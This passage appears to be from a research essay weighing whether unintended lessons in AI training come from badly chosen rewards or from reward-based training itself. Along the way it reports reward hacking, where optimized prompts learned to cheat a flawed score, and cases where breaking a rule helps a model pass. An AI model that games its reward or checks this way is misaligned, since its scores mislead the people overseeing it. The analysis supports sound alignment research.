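A reward can teach something unintended without doing harm. A model may learn to begin its replies with "Okay" or to mention goblins often, but few people would give up a useful model over either habit. Developers therefore don't need a reward that teaches *only* what they intended.

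Training on one kind of task can also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that RL on mathematics and coding tasks with checkable answers left safety guardrails intact on five tests designed to provoke harmful replies. It also proves that training with a limit on how far the model can diverge from its starting point causes no loss of safety if the reward is statistically independent of safety. That condition holds best for ordinary problems and fails in the most worrying cases, where breaking a rule helps the model pass.

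Some unintended lessons are welcome. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for the reverse of emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small model that had learned only to be helpful, on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. In the narrow versions, all the safety examples came from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. The researchers also removed examples that overlapped with another category, such as harassment examples that involved weapons, so that they could test the model on something it hadn't seen.

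The researchers wrote the examples under four sets of principles. Three came from ethical theories: consequentialism, deontology (which emphasises duties and rules) and virtue ethics (which emphasises good character). The fourth told the model to be subordinate to humans. Narrow training under each set made the model significantly safer on a general benchmark and on the category the researchers had removed. The models also picked up the outlook behind their examples. For example, a model trained narrowly on consequentialist responses agreed more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones.

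The choice of principles affected how well the lesson spread. The principles that worked best with broad training weren't always the best with narrow training. The result shows that spillover isn't a defect in itself, but it came from supervised fine-tuning of one small model, so a reward might not have the same effect.

### Where does the fault lie?

One position is that the fault lies in what developers choose to reward. Its theoretical basis is a 2018 result by Leike and colleagues, which Skalse and colleagues cite. It holds that for any desired behaviour, some reward in principle makes that behaviour the best available. Kerr took a similar view of organisations, tracing most of their follies to badly chosen measures. More recently, Del Pinal and colleagues come close to this position when they argue that developers should choose a model's principles partly by how well those principles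 carry over to new situations.

Anyone who claims that a practical reward could teach only what was intended would have to name a target that developers could have identified and measured in advance. Training on that target would have to remove the unintended lesson without teaching a serious new one, and the improvement would have to last as models became more capable. OpenAI's safe completions meet part of this standard, but the company adopted them after seeing what refusal training had done.

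The opposing position, which Wang and Huang state most explicitly, is that training by reward is itself at fault. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare rewards to contracts, which can never cover every situation, and call misspecified rewards unavoidable. Skalse and colleagues suggest that alternatives such as imitation may be more promising. Rogero claims only that proxies track human aims incompletely and that nobody has found a solution that keeps working as capabilities grow rapidly.

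Defenders of this position would have to show that the best available reward still causes serious harm, since a proof that some loss exists would hold even if the loss were only 0.1%. They would also have to show that other ways of training a model to the same level of ability avoid the harm.

The second task looks harder, because side lessons also occur without RL. Rogero cites a model trained on labelled scans to detect pneumonia. It had partly learned to recognise which hospitals had more cases, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports a similar problem with a method that rewrites a model's instructions, but not the model itself, to raise its score. When the score was flawed, cheating generally increased and true performance fell. Since the new instructions described the cheats in words, the researchers could have a language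 model delete those passages. Doing so lowered the flawed score but raised true performance. These cases suggest that optimising for any imperfect proxy causes the trouble, whether or not the proxy is a reward.

Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with rewards and the other by imitating solutions that experts had checked, until both succeeded equally often. Researchers who didn't know which copy was which would then look for unintended lessons in both. If only the rewarded copy had learned serious ones, that would be good evidence against training by reward.
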